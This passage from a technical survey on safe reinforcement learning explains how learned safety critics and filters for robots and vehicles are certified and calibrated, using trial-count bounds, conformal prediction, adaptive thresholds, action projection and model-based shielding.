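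*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that lets the agent gradually go beyond its initial safe policy. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a cautious estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the action and then returns to the safe policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches to the safe policy. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the agent can take the action only if the estimate is below 6, ignoring discounting.

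The estimate includes a penalty wherever several learned models of the environment disagree. As the agent collects data, the models agree more, the penalty shrinks, and SOOPER allows more actions. During training, the agent also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which encourages it to collect this data.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They assume that the initial policy is safe, that the models' uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the environment changes smoothly at a known maximum rate. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid three tyres, SOOPER earned about twice the initial policy's reward and kept within the cost limit throughout learning in five runs. Unlike Safe-Support Q-Learning, SOOPER permits some cost, so it can learn that the railed bridge is safe, but only if the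 first step onto it fits within the budget.

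## Can a learned safety value be checked before the agent relies on it?

A designer can check a safety critic by freezing the agent, running it many times and counting the failures. Unlike the tolerance bounds described earlier, this test doesn't require a limit on the critic's largest error. But the result applies only to that frozen agent under the test conditions. A designer who has a model of the environment can instead check each action before the agent takes it.

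### How many safe trials are enough?

Suppose a robot with an action filter completes N independent trials without a violation. If its true violation rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^N. The designer picks a small number β and runs enough trials that

(1 − p)^N ≤ β

For p = 0.001 and β = 10^-6, N is 13,809. A robot that violates its limits in at least 0.1% of trials has at most a one-in-a-million chance of completing that many trials without a violation. Passing the test therefore supports a violation rate below 0.1%, with confidence 1 − 10^-6.

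Supporting a lower violation rate takes many more additional trials than raising the confidence level does. At 95% confidence, 2,995 trials would be enough for the same rate. To support a rate below 0.01% at the original confidence, the designer needs about 138,000 trials.

The test also rejects many good robots. One with a true rate of 0.01%, ten times better than required, still has a 75% chance of at least one violation in 13,809 trials. If k violations occur in N trials, the designer can use the more general condition

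Σ (N choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

The left side is the chance of seeing k violations or fewer. With one violation, it takes about 16,700 trials to support the same rate at the same confidence.

A tuned threshold's record is much weaker evidence, even if it comes from similar trials. Suppose a designer tries three thresholds, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and runs 50 trials of each. The chance that at least one of them shows no violations is 94%. If the designer keeps that one, its perfect record is mostly luck. SEVI's thresholds are tuned in this sense, because Shithil and Liu chose them from 100 recorded runs. To get a certificate, the designer has to fix the threshold first and then run new trials.

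### Shifting the threshold of a learned value

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses random trials to correct a learned Hamilton–Jacobi safety value, where higher means safer. A reachable tube is the set of states from which the system will end up in a given region, here a collision, whatever it does. In the main example, three cars drive at constant speed and must steer to avoid each other. The state has nine variables, too many to compute the value on a grid, so a neural network learns the safety value and a policy for avoiding collisions.

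If the network were exact, every state with a value above 0 would be safe. To allow for its errors, the designer raises the threshold from 0 to some δ:

1. Take all states whose learned value is above δ.
2. Draw N states from this set at random.
3. Simulate the learned safe policy from each one and count the collisions, k.
4. Use the formula above to find the largest unsafe share of the set that is consistent with k.
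5. If this share is too large, raise δ, which makes the set smaller, and repeat.

Lin and Bansal set β to 10^-16, so trying even a thousand values of δ would hardly weaken the guarantee.

The earlier method allowed no collisions (k = 0), so a few bad states could make δ very high. Allowing some collisions lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% but made the certified set 45% larger. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations ended in a collision. This supports a safe share of at least 99.979% at 90% confidence, or about 99.97% at confidence 1 − 10^-16.

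Raising the threshold δ can't help if the network ranks the states badly. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no threshold gave a set of states that was 99.99% safe. Lin and Bansal then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, giving most of the weight to errors that made a state look too safe, and could then certify a sizeable set.

Conformal prediction is a more direct way to shift the threshold. Suppose a designer runs 99 trials and records how far the learned safety value exceeded the true one in each, counting 0 if it did not. The 95th smallest of these errors is 0.4 metres, so the designer subtracts 0.4 from all future estimates. If the next trial comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than 0.4. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

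The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 trials the designer might have drawn. For any one set, the true figure is typically between 93% and 97%. The sampling method is called scenario optimisation, and Lin and Bansal proved that conformal prediction reduces to it. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses their method to correct its learned values.

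Both methods limit the share of sampled states that are unsafe, but they don't identify where those states are. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set can contain a future sample with the required probability without being close to the full set of states the system can reach. If the unsafe 0.02% of states are on the fastest route to the goal, a reward-seeking agent will visit them far more often than random sampling would.

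### A calibrated filter on the highway

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) apply conformal prediction to safety critics trained by reinforcement learning. In their simulation, a car has to overtake the vehicle ahead and avoid an oncoming one. They trained five critics, each with its own safe policy, using DDPG and the backup from Fisac and colleagues.

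To calibrate the critics, they sampled one state from each of 10,000 trajectories, ran the safe policy from there and compared the outcome with the estimate. They then shifted each critic's threshold so that its error should exceed the shift in at most 6% of cases. The table shows the results of 50 test drives for each filter:

| Filter | Shift in the threshold | Drives with a violation |
|---|---|---|
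| None | – | 46% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five critics | – | 4% |

Critic 2 had the largest safety margin but the most violations. Violations also didn't fall steadily when Tabbara and colleagues made the filters stricter. They suggest two reasons, the small number of drives and a change in the states that the safe policy has to handle. A strict filter hands over control while the car is still far from danger, but the safe policy had trained mostly on states where danger was close. In the unfamiliar states, it sometimes steered the car into danger. So a stricter filter isn't always safer when the policy that takes over is also learned.

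The combined filter intervenes only if all five critics predict that the action is unsafe, so a dangerous action can get through if just one critic overestimates its safety. Each corrected estimate can be too high in up to 6% of cases. If the errors were independent, at least one of the five would be too high in up to 27% of cases. The combined filter still did about as well as the best single critic, possibly because the errors overlapped or were too small to matter.

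Calibration alone isn't enough to certify the filter, because the shifted threshold changes which states the car visits. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second phase, in which they freeze the whole system, run new drives and count the violations. Discounting doesn't distort this count, because a collision counts as a violation whatever the critic predicted. By their formula, the combined filter's two violations in 50 drives show only that the violation rate is below 12%, at 95% confidence, so a useful guarantee would require many more drives.

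### What happens when the agent keeps learning?

These certificates assume that the trials are independent, that the agent will face the same conditions in use as in testing, and that the policy and the critic stay fixed after testing. An agent that keeps learning violates all three assumptions.

Steps within an episode depend on each other, so they don't count as separate trials. For example, if an agent completes 28 episodes of 500 steps each without a violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 10% per episode, even though the agent took 14,000 steps. When the agent learns between episodes, the episodes aren't independent either, because what happens in one affects the policy in the next.

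A small change in the policy can also greatly change the situations the agent encounters. Even if an update makes no action more than 1% more likely, a particular 500-step trajectory can become up to 1.01^500, or about 145, times as likely. A certified violation rate of 0.1% could therefore rise to 14.5%. This is the worst case, but optimizing for reward can push the policy toward it if the violations occur on high-reward trajectories.

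Updating the critic changes which actions the filter allows, so the old trials no longer describe the current filter. The designer could run a new test after every update, but 1,000 updates would take nearly 14 million trials. This may be possible in a simulator, but the certificate would then apply only to the simulated robot.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, drop the assumption of independent trials and adjust the threshold while the agent is running. After each step, their method, ACoFi, recomputes the safety value of the last action from the state that followed. If the first estimate was too high by more than the current safety margin, the step counts as an error. The margin is a quantile of past errors, and the method updates the quantile's level, 1 − α_t, with the rule

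new α_t = α_t + λ(α − error)

where α is the target error rate, λ is the learning rate, and the error is 1 or 0. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α_t by 0.045, which makes the filter stricter, and each step without one raises it by 0.005. Nine good steps therefore cancel one error.

In the long run, the share of steps with an error is at most α, even if conditions change. With these settings and a starting value of 0.1, the share is within 0.038 of the target after 500 steps. This still permits about 50 errors in 500 steps. These errors can't all occur in a row, because three consecutive errors lower α_t from 0.1 to below zero, and the method then switches to the safe policy. Even so, a few errors at the most dangerous moment could cause an accident.

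The errors also measure disagreement between the critic's own estimates, not real accidents. Like the Bellman residual, this disagreement can be small even when both estimates are wrong, in which case ACoFi does not raise its margin. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft". In two simulated driving and navigation tasks, ACoFi had fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

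### Checking actions against a known model

If engineers know how a machine responds to each action, they can calculate which actions are safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) study filters based on this calculation. For a pendulum and a quadrotor, for example, they compute a set of states that the controller can keep the system in forever, despite any disturbance up to a known size. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the set. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe one.

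Safety here depends on the known model, so no error in a learned critic can cause a violation as long as the model is correct and disturbances stay within the assumed limit. A gust of wind stronger than that limit would invalidate the guarantee.

The critic now only has to estimate reward, but the filter makes this estimate harder for the policy to learn from. Suppose a car can safely accelerate by at most 0.2, and the best acceleration is 0.1. Whether the policy proposes 0.5 or 0.8, the filter applies 0.2 and the car earns the same reward. An exact critic therefore gives all proposals above 0.2 the same value, so its slope there is zero and can't move the policy toward 0.1. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They note that an inexact critic can do better here, because its errors may give the flat region a slope.

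A designer can instead build the filter into the policy, so that the critic evaluates only the actions the agent carries out. The critic then has to be accurate only for safe actions. However, training has to pass the critic's gradient back through the filter, which removes the component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, and an imperfect critic can't lessen this problem.

One remedy is to penalise the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With a weight of 1 and an executed action of 0.2, the penalty is 0.36 for proposing 0.8 and 0.09 for proposing 0.5, so the policy learns to propose actions closer to the safe ones. The critic must then also predict future penalties. When the filter is part of the policy, Markgraf and colleagues train a second critic to predict them.

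An experiment compared the two designs on four tasks, with seven training runs each. For TD3, treating the filter as part of the environment worked better on three tasks, and several runs with the filter inside the policy failed to converge. With the best correction for each task, putting the filter inside the policy worked at least as well as treating it as part of the environment on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

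When the dynamics are unknown, a designer can learn a model and estimate its errors. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts conformal bounds around a learned model's predictions, then calculates whether the system is likely to stay safe for a fixed number of steps. The guarantee depends on both the calibration data and the calculation.

### Known rules and a learned critic

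*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* combines known rules with a learned estimate of safety. In its driving task, the rules classify a move as unsafe if it puts the car in a square with a pedestrian or in a military zone. The method assumes that these rules are correct and the sensors make no errors. The rules cover only the next move, so a critic learns the probability that an entire option, such as driving to the next junction, will be safe.

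The critic's target is the safety of the next move, known from the rules, multiplied by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option. Errors can therefore spread between steps within an option, but not beyond its end. The correct value doesn't depend on which options the agent prefers, so it stays the same as the agent learns. This avoids the circularity of SQRL's critic, but the value doesn't include dangers after the option ends.

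The shield reweights options rather than blocking them. It multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the estimated probability that the option is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose option A is certain to cause a violation, but the critic gives it a 1% chance of being safe, and option B is perfectly safe. If the policy gives A a probability of 90%, the shielded agent still takes A 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it takes A 91% of the time. A small error can therefore matter if the dangerous option is rewarding enough for the policy to strongly prefer it. In the experiments, dangerous options were not that rewarding, because a violation ended the episode without reward.

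On a map where the car had a 30% chance of repeating its last move, the method had 98% fewer violations than a shield that used only the rules, or 75% fewer when the critic had to learn during the task. The method also used options instead of single moves, which affects the comparison, but the results suggest that most of the rules-only shield's violations came from dangers more than one step ahead.

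### Safety inside a learned model

Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), requires the designer to supply a definition of failure and some initial data, but not a known model or rules for safe moves. The agent learns a model of the environment and trains its filter inside that model, where entering an uncertain region counts as a failure. The agent's safety depends on learned estimates at every stage: the model, the model's uncertainty, the filter and the Q-function that trains the filter.

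That Q-function uses a reward of 1 for each safe step and a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) for failure. An exact Q-value therefore gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. At γ = 0.99, a Q-value of 0 means the expected time to failure is at least 69 steps. If the learned Q-value or the model is wrong, this bound may be wrong too.

Before the agent uses a new filter, the algorithm tests it in runs simulated with the learned model. It stops training the filter when the average length of these runs no longer improves. This practical rule doesn't guarantee any limit on the failure rate, and it can't reveal errors in the model.

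The Dyna-SAuR paper also compares the model with the real simulator on a cart-and-pole task. In the first five rounds of one training run, every tested action inside the trusted region had a one-step prediction error below 0.01. The model was accurate over a considerably larger region than the trusted one, so the uncertainty limit was cautious. Small errors can still add up over a long simulated run.

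Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods it was compared with, and at most one failure per run on the cart-and-pole task. But these counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. Data collection took 30,000 steps for the cart and pole. It took 4 million for a two-legged walker, because the walker's filter needed accurate predictions across a six-dimensional range of actions.
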